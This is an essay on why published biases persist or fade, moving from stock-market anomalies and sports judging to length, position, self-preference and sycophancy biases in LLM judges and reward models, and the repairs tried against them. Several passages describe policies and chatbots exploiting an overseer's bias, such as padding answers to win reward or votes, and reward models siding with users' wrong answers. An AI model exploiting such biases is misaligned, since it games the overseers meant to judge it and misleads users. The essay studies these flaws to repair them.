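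If publication caused the decline, the mined ratios should have held up better. Their overlap with published anomalies probably doesn't explain why they didn't. The program did rediscover several anomalies, including the poor returns of companies that invest heavily or issue a lot of new shares, and traders acting on a published pattern would also have moved the prices behind a similar unpublished one. But the results barely changed when Chen and colleagues dropped every mined ratio whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with its matched published predictor.

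Calendar time may matter more than publication. For predictors not attributed to risk, the 42% decline in returns after the sample period falls to zero once the regression also allows for a general drop in anomaly returns after 2004. The zero estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Around that time, US exchanges switched from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to cents, and electronic trading took over. LeCompte, in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, describes a 2024 paper by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues that associates 61% of the decay in 204 anomalies with such improvements in trading conditions and gives publication a smaller role.

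McLean and Pontiff had anticipated this objection. They removed whatever was common to all anomalies in each month and still found returns 53% lower after publication. This test is stricter in principle because it compares published and unpublished anomalies in the same month. But the median publication year in their collection was 2001, so few unpublished anomalies were left for comparison in the later years.

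Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, followed 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. The average US return fell from 0.74% a month in the original samples to 0.29% after publication, and their regressions put the decline at 62%, or 66% when they weighted companies by size. In the other 38 markets, monthly returns averaged 0.37–0.48% in the original sample years and 0.42–0.56% after publication, depending on how they combined the markets. Investors in those markets can read American journals, so an effect of publication should appear there as well.

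Jacobs and Müller conclude that barriers keep arbitrage money out of foreign markets. In support of this, returns abroad tended to fall after publication when they looked only at large companies and at anomalies that had been about equally profitable in the United States and abroad. In one such comparison, returns fell 25–38% abroad and 76–82% in the United States, though most of the foreign declines in these comparisons were not statistically reliable. The American decline may also be due more to the changes in American trading than to journal publication. Under either explanation, public knowledge of an anomaly does little to reduce its returns unless traders can act on it cheaply.

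Two recent papers add to the doubts about crowding, the idea that returns shrink because too many traders make the same trades. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that the same decline can result from chance or from changes in risk, trading costs or the choice of sample. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) studied investment strategies that firms launched based on simulated past returns. Those launched after unusually good runs declined most, and launching alongside many similar strategies had no detectable effect on average.

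So luck probably accounts for between a quarter and a half of the average decline, and a real change in returns accounts for the rest. It remains unsettled how much of that change is due to publication and how much to cheaper trading in general.

### Anomalies that seemed to come back

Post-earnings announcement drift is the best candidate for an anomaly that came back after disappearing. When a company reports surprisingly good profits, its share price has tended to keep rising for weeks instead of adjusting at once. As the UCLA Anderson Review recounts, Charles Martineau reported in 2022 that the drift had started to disappear from all but the smallest stocks in 2001 and was gone by 2006. Journals then accepted two papers in 2025 that found the drift still occurs. These papers contradict Martineau's finding, so the disagreement may be about whether the drift ever disappeared.

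Some anomalies grew after publication. McLean and Pontiff mention momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman described it in 1993 and found in 2001 that its returns had increased. This does not show an anomaly that fell, stayed down for a while and clearly recovered. A real recovery would be hard to distinguish from a few good years because the returns are so noisy.

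### What happens when the exploited party doesn't adjust

Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $90 because of an anomaly. A fund that knows about the anomaly buys the share, which pushes the price up to, say, $94. The next fund to read about the anomaly finds less profit left, and its purchases shrink the profit further. Exploiting the error therefore reduces it, even though neither fund cares whether prices are right.

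A bias in an AI overseer, unlike a stock-market anomaly, does not shrink as it is exploited. If a reward model gives long answers a bonus of 0.4 points, a policy gets the full bonus every time it gives a long answer, even if other policies trained against the same reward model are exploiting it too. The bias stays at full strength until somebody repairs the overseer, so it has no natural half-life.

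A chatbot that pads its answers gains an advantage on a leaderboard at first but loses it once every rival pads too, much as a stock-market anomaly stops paying once enough traders exploit it. The trading makes the stock price more accurate, whereas the leaderboard's voters stay as biased as before. All the answers are now longer, and any company that goes back to short ones will lose votes.

The incentives also differ. A trader earns money by correcting a price, while a developer has to pay for new labels or another training run to correct an overseer, and may see its model's scores drop as a result. On a public leaderboard, the companies that exploit a bias usually have neither the power to repair it nor a reason to want it repaired.

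Another difference is that anyone with a brokerage account can help correct an American share price, but only the owner of a reward model can retrain the copy they use. The foreign markets that Jacobs and Müller studied may be a closer parallel to AI oversight. Anomalies there were public knowledge, but few traders were in a position to act on them, and the anomalies persisted on average.

The timescales don't transfer to AI overseers either. The original stock samples covered 27 years on average, and the decline took most of a decade. Developers replace their overseers far more often than that, so it is probably better to measure how long a bias lasts in repairs than in years.

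People stop correcting an error when further correction is no longer worth it to them. This lesson from finance doesn't depend on prices adjusting by themselves. Traders stop when the remaining profit no longer covers the cost of trading, and developers stop when another round of labels would cost more than the remaining errors do, or when a stronger correction would throw away useful information. If so, little should remain of biases that are easy to correct, such as position bias, and more should remain of biases that are hard to separate from quality.

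Publicity can also have opposite effects in the two settings. Short selling rose after anomalies were published, which shows that some readers of the papers were looking for something to exploit, and their trades helped to shrink the anomalies. But companies that exploit a judge's published bias to climb a leaderboard don't weaken the bias. Until the judge's owner fixes it, exploitation can rise above its level on the day of publication, and the remaining share can exceed 100%.

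## Human judges whose bias was made public

Traders shrink a published pricing anomaly because they make money by correcting the price. Referees earn nothing by correcting a bias, so publicity can reduce bias among officials only by influencing the officials themselves or the people who appoint them. Human raters of AI answers are in much the same position. In basketball, a newspaper story exposed the referees' bias, whereas in figure skating the governing body responded to a scandal by hiding which judge had given which mark.

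### Basketball referees after May 2007

In May 2007 the New York Times reported on its front page that referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main US professional league, called more fouls on players of another race. The finding came from a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers. Television networks and sports radio covered the story, and LeBron James, Kobe Bryant and the league's commissioner all commented on it, so few referees can have missed it. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) treated the publicity as a natural experiment and compared the seasons before and after it.

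Black and white players tend to play different roles, so a difference in their foul rates is not by itself evidence of bias. The test is whether that difference changes with the race of the three referees. In the seasons starting in 2003 to 2006, crews with no white referee called 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes (the length of a game) on white players and 4.40 on black players, a gap of 0.73. All-white crews called 4.67 and 4.23, a gap of 0.44. In the four seasons after the publicity, the gap was 0.48 with no white referee and 0.47 with all-white crews.

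The main estimates also adjust for each player's and each referee's usual foul rate, home advantage and whether the player started the game.

| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from a crew entirely of another race | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

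The original bias was about 4% of the average foul rate, or one extra foul for every five and a half full games a player spends on court. The middle row shows that the bias was no smaller in new data by 2006. This rules out luck in the original finding, because a lucky result should have shrunk in new data, as some stock anomalies do. It also rules out a bias that was already fading.

Pope and colleagues then checked whether the league had removed the bias by changing who refereed. Of the 66 referees who worked at least 100 games in 2003–2006, 11 left or cut back sharply afterwards, and these 11 had been very slightly less biased than their colleagues of the same race. The 12 newcomers were, if anything, slightly more biased than the rest. Mixed-race crews, which show less bias, became more common in 2006 and 2007 but then slowly declined, so they don't explain four seasons without bias.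 League administrators said by telephone that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives.

That leaves the referees themselves, and the working paper concludes that they most likely changed their decisions once they knew about the bias. The journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious. Its abstract lists voluntary change by referees, adjustments by players and pressure from the institution as possible mechanisms, and compares the result to a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because someone is watching them. The mechanism matters to anyone hoping to copy the result, because an effect of being watched could end when the watching does, while a referee's knowledge of a bias might last for years.

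The statistical evidence for the fall from 0.230 to zero is also weak. The change has a standard error of 0.130, so it is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% interval around the final estimate runs from about −0.17 to 0.17, so up to three quarters of the earlier bias could have remained. If the two earlier samples are treated as independent, the table's figures can be used to combine them, and the drop is then about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 5% threshold. A separate test on yearly estimates did find a significant break in 2007.

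There is no comparison group either, because every referee in the league was exposed to the story at the same time. Any effect of the story is therefore mixed with the effects of whatever else changed in 2007. In July of that year, the public learned that the referee Tim Donaghy had been betting on games, including ones he officiated, and the whole profession came under suspicion. Referees worried about looking corrupt had a reason to call fouls more carefully, whether or not they had read about racial bias.

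The bias probably fell a long way and stayed low for up to four seasons. The data end with the season that began in 2010, so they can't show whether it returned after the publicity faded.

### Figure skating hides its judges' marks

International skating had two judging scandals in four years. At the 1998 Olympics, one judge recorded another announcing a planned ranking before the event. At the 2002 Games, a French judge said her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, though she later withdrew the statement.

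The International Skating Union (ISU) responded by making marks anonymous from the 2002–03 season. Score sheets still showed every mark, but not which judge had given it. The reasoning was that a judge's promise of a vote would be worth less to a buyer who couldn't check whether the judge had kept it.

Anonymity also hid the evidence that outsiders had used to study bias, but not all of it. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, compared the same skater's scores at events with and without a judge from the skater's country, using the model

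$$s_{crp} = b\,j_{cr} + a_c + n_r + e_{crp}$$

where $s_{crp}$ is the panel's score for competitor $c$'s performance $p$ in round $r$. The term $j_{cr}$ is 1 if the panel includes a compatriot and 0 otherwise, $a_c$ is the competitor's usual quality, and $n_r$ is how generous the judging was in that round. The coefficient $b$ is the whole advantage of having a compatriot on the panel. It includes the compatriot's own generosity and any favours from the other judges.

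On the old scale, where a judge's two marks added up to at most 12, the advantage was 0.053 points before the scandal (standard error 0.043) and 0.064 under anonymity (standard error 0.035). *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014), a later article for general readers, described this as biases getting about 20% larger. But the increase of 0.011 is only about a fifth of its own standard error, and the original paper says it is not statistically significant.

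These numbers don't show that the repair made the bias worse, but there is stronger evidence that it failed. The ISU had enlarged the panels at the same time, from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's influence and shrunk the advantage. From 2003 it also phased in a new scoring system that gave fixed points for the difficulty of each jump and spin, and left judges to score only the quality of execution and the overall impression. The compatriot advantage appeared in the parts that judges scored and not in the fixed points, which suggests that skaters weren't simply performing better in front of panels that included a judge from their own country. Measured against the spread between skaters in a round, the advantage in the total score was 0.051 standard deviations, compared with 0.043 before the scandal.

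Anonymity probably failed because it stopped not only people who had bought a vote from checking it, but also journalists, rival teams and statisticians. The ISU promised to monitor judges internally instead. Zitzewitz objects that outside monitors compete with one another to find bias, while a single internal monitor can be captured or may prefer not to look.

Vote trading also seems to have survived. Under the new system, a compatriot on the skater's own panel added 0.390 points to the judged parts of the skater's score, and each compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event added another 0.094. An ice dancing judge could probably help a pairs skater only by trading favours.

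### After the names came back

In 2014, a proposal to end judges' anonymity won by 30 votes to 24, but Smith reports that it needed a two-thirds majority. In 2016, skating federations voted almost unanimously to end anonymity, and from the 2016–17 season anyone could again see which judge had given which mark.

Once figure skating judges' names were published, their home-country favouritism was plainly visible. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* covers major competitions up to December 2017. Judges gave their compatriots an average of 3.4 points more than the rest of the panel did, on totals that run from the 40s to above 220. Among more than 200 judges, 27 favoured their compatriots so consistently that chance would produce such a pattern less than once in 100,000 times. Sixteen of the 27 were about to judge at the 2018 Olympics.

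This figure measures the level of bias but not how it changed. Nobody can compute it for the years when judges were anonymous, because the calculation requires knowing which mark came from the skater's compatriot. Fang and Ho did study the change, and *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reports that they found no reduction in bias from transparency in skating. Braeunig points out that their analysis didn't account for some judges giving everyone higher marks.

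Later events fit a bias that publicity has not removed. The ISU suspended two Chinese judges after the 2018 Games, but Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, found that the two were neither the only biased judges nor the worst. At the 2022 Olympics, six seasons into the named era, Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, estimates that skating judges gave compatriots an extra 0.27 points on each technical element, on a scale from −5 to +5. That estimate does allow for each judge's general generosity. And at the 2026 Games, AP reported, a French judge favoured the French ice dancers over their American rivals by nearly eight points, enough to decide the gold medal. (One wide margin doesn't prove bias, and the ISU stood by the scores.)

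So the same remedy, exposure, apparently worked within a few years in basketball and hasn't worked in skating.

### Does training last?

An AI company that finds a bias in its raters is more likely to retrain them than to publicize the bias. It then matters how long the effect of the training lasts and whether it carries over to tasks the training didn't cover.

Lai and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: II*, tested nine brief interventions on 6,321 people, measuring how readily they associated each race with good or bad words. All nine immediately reduced racial preference, but none still had an effect when the researchers tested again several hours to several days later. The study measured associations, not decisions, so it doesn't contradict the basketball result, but it suggests that being made aware of a bias once is a weak explanation for four seasons of change.

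Longer training in reasoning works better. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people either play a computer game or watch a video about errors such as seeking only evidence that confirms a belief. The game gave players feedback on their own mistakes and then more practice. It reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video had a smaller effect, reducing bias by at least 19% at both points.

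Evidence that the benefits of bias training carry over to other kinds of task is harder to find. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed the literature and found only 12 peer-reviewed studies that tested people at least two weeks after training. Of these, 11 used games and one tested whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of task. They concluded that there was too little evidence to expect such training to improve real-life decisions much. In an encouraging field test, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) put an unannounced business case into students' ordinary courses and found that those who had already been trained were less likely to be misled by its confirming evidence.

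None of this involved people comparing chatbot answers. Raters trained to discount padding may well keep doing so for a couple of months, which is long enough for a typical labelling contract, but I would not expect the habit to protect them against a flattering tone that their training didn't cover.

### Correcting the votes and leaving the voters alone

LMArena can't retrain its raters, because they are anonymous visitors who may vote once and never return. It corrects the arithmetic instead. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, describe the method, which the site calls style control. The ordinary ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength $\beta$ for each AI model. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

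$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here $z$ holds four differences between the two answers, in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The method divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, then rescales the results to a common spread. An extra hundred tokens therefore counts for more between short answers than between long ones. The regression estimates the strengths $\beta$ and the style weights $\gamma$ together from the same votes, and the site ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

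Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are equally good and one writes answers that are longer by one standard deviation, it wins about 56% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would credit it with a lead of some 43 points on the site's scale, and style control would credit it with none. In the first corrected ranking, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. (AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, has a similar correction for length.)

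The correction works on old votes as well as new ones and doesn't wear off, which no rater training can match. But it can only remove the effects of features included in $z$. Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick, which gave long answers full of emoticons, ranked second without style control and still ranked fifth with it. In 2025 LMArena added tone and emoji to the regression and found that voters favoured cheerful answers even when length and formatting were equal.

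The regression also doesn't separate padding from substance, so style control can lower the scores of models whose longer answers really are better. A developer who trains on the raw votes, or on users' ratings of a chatbot, still gets the full length bias.

### Who is watching, and who does the hiring

The officials' incentives explain the different outcomes in basketball and skating better than visibility alone, since outsiders could identify skating judges' marks before 2002 and again after 2016. NBA referees work for the league, which wants accurate calls. National federations choose skating judges, and a judge who marks compatriots strictly may not be chosen again. Zitzewitz found that federations tended to pick their most biased judges, which makes this a case of deliberately exploiting an overseer's bias.

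Ski jumping judges also favour their compatriots. Unlike in skating, though, the international federation picks the judges for the Olympics, and it picks the less biased ones. Ski jumping judges therefore show less favouritism at minor events, where they are still hoping for selection, while skating judges show more. The other judges on a ski jumping panel also slightly lower their marks for a jumper favoured by a judge from the same country, enough to cancel the advantage. Snowboarding's federation appoints its judges too, and in Braeunig's comparison from the 2022 Olympics their bias was about a tenth of the skating judges' (0.01 standard deviations against 0.12). Braeunig attributes the difference mainly to snowboarders' more international upbringing in the sport, but a comparison of two sports can't separate that from the effect of who appoints the judges.

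Feedback also has to be able to detect the bias. The ISU's monitoring flagged marks that fell too far from the panel's average on a single performance. BuzzFeed News rebuilt the system from public documents and found that it flagged barely 1% of marks for technical elements. A judge could add a little to every compatriot's score for years without triggering it. But stricter checks of this kind could lead judges to avoid trouble by guessing what marks their colleagues will give, a risk that Braeunig's review raises.

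Rater vendors face a harder version of this problem. A skating judge's national bias stands out because the other judges come from other countries. If most raters prefer long answers, the rater who doesn't is the outlier, and a vendor that scores raters by how often they agree will correct the wrong person. To find a shared bias, the vendor needs a test designed for it, such as pairs of answers that differ only in length, and it needs to give each rater their individual results.

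Even then, raters have a harder job than the referees had, because race should never affect a referee's call, but length sometimes does reflect quality. A rater who learns about length bias still has to judge how much to discount length, and can easily discount it too much.

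## Known biases that survive repair in LLM judges and reward models

By 2024 researchers had documented position bias, length bias, self-preference and sycophancy in AI overseers, and repairs followed quickly. Tests published in 2026 still find all four, though usually weaker than before. Length bias is sometimes reversed, with some reward models marking good long answers down. Human raters can overcorrect in the same way when they learn that they favour long answers.

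### From first report to 2026

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) recounts that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, found that LLM judges favoured answers for their position in the comparison, for their length, or for coming from the judge's own model family. The usual remedy for position bias, asking for a verdict with the answers in each order, dates from the same period. In 2024 Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto published a length correction for AlpacaEval, a test that relies on an LLM judge. That year, other researchers proposed panels of judges from different model families so that no family's preference for itself decides the result. Fein and colleagues cite evidence of sycophancy from 2023 and 2024.

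None of this has removed position bias from the judges themselves. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they still changed 13–20% of their verdicts when only the order of the answers changed.

| Bias | First documented | A published repair | A 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2023 | Judging both orders (2023–24) | 13–20% of verdicts depend on order (Yin and colleagues) |
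| Length | 2023 | Length-controlled AlpacaEval (2024) | Changing length overturns 11–74% of correct verdicts (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Self-preference | 2023 | Mixed panels of judges (2024) | About a tenth of the measured effect survives a better control (Roytburg and colleagues) |
| Sycophancy | 2023 | Retraining on counterexamples (2025) | Reward models back a user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases (Fein and colleagues) |

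None of the four biases is known to have disappeared two to three years after publication. No single overseer has been in use all that time, though, because developers keep replacing their judges and reward models. Each new generation seems to develop the same biases, often in a weaker form.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed rival. Length control corrects this win rate much as style control corrects LMArena's ranking. A regression estimates how much the judge's verdicts depend on the difference in length, then predicts the win rate if both models' answers were equally long. For example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the difference in length accounts for 0.30 of that 0.41, subtracting it leaves 0.11, or a corrected win rate of about 53%.

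Correcting win rates for answer length can change whether a repair appears to help or harm. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* used a reward model to choose training examples for a small Llama model, which then won 49.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, or 37.8% with length control. Repeating the training with a length penalty added to the reward model's scores lowered the ordinary win rate to 46.9%, but raised the length-controlled rate to 44.0% and made the answers a fifth shorter.

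Like style control, though, length control changes only the published number and leaves the overseer as biased as before.

### Reward models that now penalise length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics, where padding a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. For each problem they collected a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). If length had no influence, a reward model would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or padded.

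| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong answer | Padded correct answer beats wrong answer | Padded, after Fein and colleagues' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The 2023 DeBERTa model has the classic bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance on short answers, and padding raises its accuracy to 84%, so almost all of its apparent skill on padded answers is a response to length. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, now penalize padding so heavily that they score padded correct answers below wrong ones.

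This counts as overcorrection because the padded answer is correct and loses to a wrong one. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers would do little harm.

Statistical corrections can overshoot just as badly. RM-Bench tests reward models on easy pairs, in which the better answer has the more polished style, and hard pairs, in which it has the plainer style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports that a regression-based length correction raised one reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered its accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction only moved errors from one kind of pair to the other, which a test on hard pairs alone would have missed.

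A fixed penalty of one point per thousand characters did better. It raised accuracy by ten points on hard pairs, lowered it by six on easy ones, and raised overall accuracy to 73.0%. The paper's own method, which edits individual neurons, avoided this trade-off on this model, but mainly because it changed accuracy on each kind of pair by less than a point.

Zhou and colleagues tested three of the same newer reward models on general requests and found that the old bias towards longer answers remained. Lengthening the worse answer in each pair and shortening the better one overturned 38% of the AllenAI model's correct verdicts, about 16% of Skywork-Llama-8B's and 12.5% of Skywork-Qwen-8B's. Some of those reversals are noise, and shortening an answer may remove something useful. Even so, the same model apparently penalises padding in a mathematics solution and rewards it elsewhere. A single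 per-word penalty can't repair both errors, because it would need to be smaller for mathematics and larger for general requests.

### Projecting a bias out of the activations

Fein and colleagues' repair finds the direction in a reward model's activations that represents the unwanted feature, by comparing average activations with and without it, and removes that direction before the model computes its score. Let $h$ be the activations for an answer and $p$ the direction, scaled to length one. The product $p^\top h$ measures how strongly the activations point in that direction, and the repair subtracts that part:

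$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1, which removes the direction completely.

In most reward models the final score is a weighted sum of the activations, $r = w^\top h + b$. The repair then has the same effect as leaving the activations alone and changing the weights to

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p$$

Suppose $h$ contained only two numbers, one for correctness and one for wordiness, with weights of 1 and 0.4. Projecting out the wordiness direction, $(0, 1)$, would change the weights to 1 and 0. The result would be the same if the wordiness weight were −0.4, so one method can help both the old reward model that rewards padding and the newer ones that penalise it.

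The last column of the earlier table shows how well this worked for length. In the DeBERTa model, the gap between padded and short answers shrank from 34 points to less than one. In the AllenAI model, it shrank from 25 points to about 6, leaving roughly a quarter of the bias. Skywork-Llama-8B started with a smaller gap, but almost three quarters of it remained, and the improvement was not statistically reliable.

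The bias against hedged answers responded best to repair. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and checked whether the models still rated it above a wrong answer with no hedge. Before the repair, the hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. After the repair, the loss was below two points in every model, and two models were slightly more accurate with the hedge than without it.

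This repair had a drawback that the average does not show. When a reward model can identify the correct answer, it should prefer the direct version to the hedged one. On one mathematics test, Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 100% of such cases before the repair but only 60% afterwards. When the model had picked the wrong answer, it preferred the direct version only 51% of the time after the repair, so its response to hedging had begun to depend slightly on whether it had identified the correct answer.

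Position bias takes an unusual form in reward models, which score one answer at a time and so have no first or second answer to favour. Fein and colleagues listed four options in the question and moved the correct one through positions A to D. They report that the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 2 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. The DeBERTa model had the largest, which the repair cut from 27.7 points to 4.3. The repair also helped two of the newer models a little, but did almost nothing for the other two.

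The repairs barely reduced general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the five models averaged 70.1% before repair and 69.3% after all three repairs together. Fein and colleagues also had each model pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems it had not seen, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy against the repaired scores. Such training can expose side effects that picking among finished answers would not.

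The right projection strength differs between models. In another test, the researchers attached the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had the answer right. Full-strength projection doubled that correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because this model already used the labels sensibly. At half strength, the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B did not fall.

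### Why sycophancy resists the same repair

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which each reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24–63% of cases.

The AllenAI model agreed with users 58% of the time when they were wrong and 99.6% of the time when they were right. Skywork-Qwen-8B did best, at 24% and 96%. The figures for the old DeBERTa model were 63% and 60%, which looks more like disruption by any suggestion than like flattery.

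Projection could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The two-number example shows how this can happen if agreement replaces wordiness and the weights stay at 1 for correctness and 0.4 for agreement. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them also tend to be correct, and the direction that separates them from other answers points partly towards correctness. If that direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, projecting it out changes the weights to about 0.45 and −0.34. The repaired model then rewards correctness less than half as much as before and penalises agreement.

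Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, had more success with a similar method. They edited the final weights directly, using the same algebra as above, but found the directions differently and set a separate strength for each feature. They searched for the strength that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a fixed amount. They then trained two small policies against one reward model, with and without the edits, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. With the edits, the average sycophancy rating was 0.04 instead of 0.08 for the first policy and 0.03 instead of 0.11 for the second. Rated quality rose for the first policy and held steady for the second.

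The two findings are compatible. A policy's sycophancy rating can fall even if the policy also loses some useful agreement, which is what Fein and colleagues were checking for. The ratings were also low to begin with. But this evidence comes from trained policies, which many studies of repairs don't include, and it suggests that sycophancy is difficult but not impossible to edit out.

Much of the bias remains even after Liu and colleagues' edits. They built a test from pairs of answers where human voters preferred the one with the less attractive style. On average, five reward models agreed with the voters on 33% of these pairs before the edits and 51% afterwards, which is a large gain but still no better than chance.

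### Reversal rates across LLM judges

JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of judges and covers twelve biases and 18 overseers. The table gives reversal rates (the share of correct verdicts that a planted bias overturns) for ten of the overseers.

| Overseer | All biases | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | Position | Net accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
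| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 25.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 45.8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 21.5 |
| Auto-J-13B (fine-tuned judge) | 38.5% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 15.5% | 21.0 |
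| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned judge) | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 45.4% | 30.8% | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (reward model) | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | – | 1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (reward model) | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | – | 14.2 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, subtracts the verdicts that changed from wrong to right, which makes the strong judges look much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 384 correct verdicts but corrected 291 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.1 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest of the general-purpose models, lost ten times as much. The net figure can hide biases that cancel out, so neither column is sufficient alone.

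General ability seems to have helped judges more than specialised training did. Some of the worst results came from models fine-tuned specifically to grade answers. Both reward models are about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one reverses twice as many verdicts as the other, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show which is more biased.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, which seems to contradict these figures. On a scale from −1 to 1, no model's preference for the first answer exceeded 0.04. But Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, which makes a fair verdict easy. Order probably matters more when the answers differ and the choice is close. Position bias is the one bias that developers can largely cancel without changing the judge, if they pay to run each comparison in both orders and count a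 disagreement as a tie.

Soumik found a much stronger preference for formatting. On the same scale, four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76 in favour of answers with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time, so readability explains only a small part of the preference.

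### Retraining a judge on planted biases

Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it on pairs in which the worse answer carried a planted bias. Its reversal rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without planted biases lowered the rate to 20.7%, so the planted biases account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points of improvement.

Adding more planted pairs did not help. The reversal rate was 10.8% with one planted pair for every four ordinary pairs, and 11.9% with equal numbers. By then, the judge's accuracy on a general benchmark had dropped from 60.7% to 53.2%. Some of the bias seems to survive repair and keep the rate from falling further, although part of any reversal rate is noise that no repair could remove.

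The results also suggest that the retrained judge overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and on 77.4% of the same pairs after the researchers had planted biases in them. If it had merely learned to ignore the planted features, it should have scored about the same on both. Apparently it had learned to mark down any answer with such a feature. That rule raises accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, because the researchers planted features such as length and formatting in the worse answer. It would lower accuracy on Fein and colleagues' length test, which puts the padding in the correct answer. On a benchmark with only one of these designs, an overcorrected judge can look like a repaired one.

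### Warnings and self-critique

A developer who rents a judge from another company usually can't retrain it or edit its activations, but can change its input. Yin and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on seven biases. One adds a warning that names the bias to the judge's prompt. The other asks the judge to check its first verdict for the named bias and then decide again.

Self-critique improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The largest gain was for length bias in Gemma 4, where accuracy rose from 76% to 92%. Warnings improved results in only 13 combinations and worsened them in seven. Warnings about formatting made all three models slightly less accurate.

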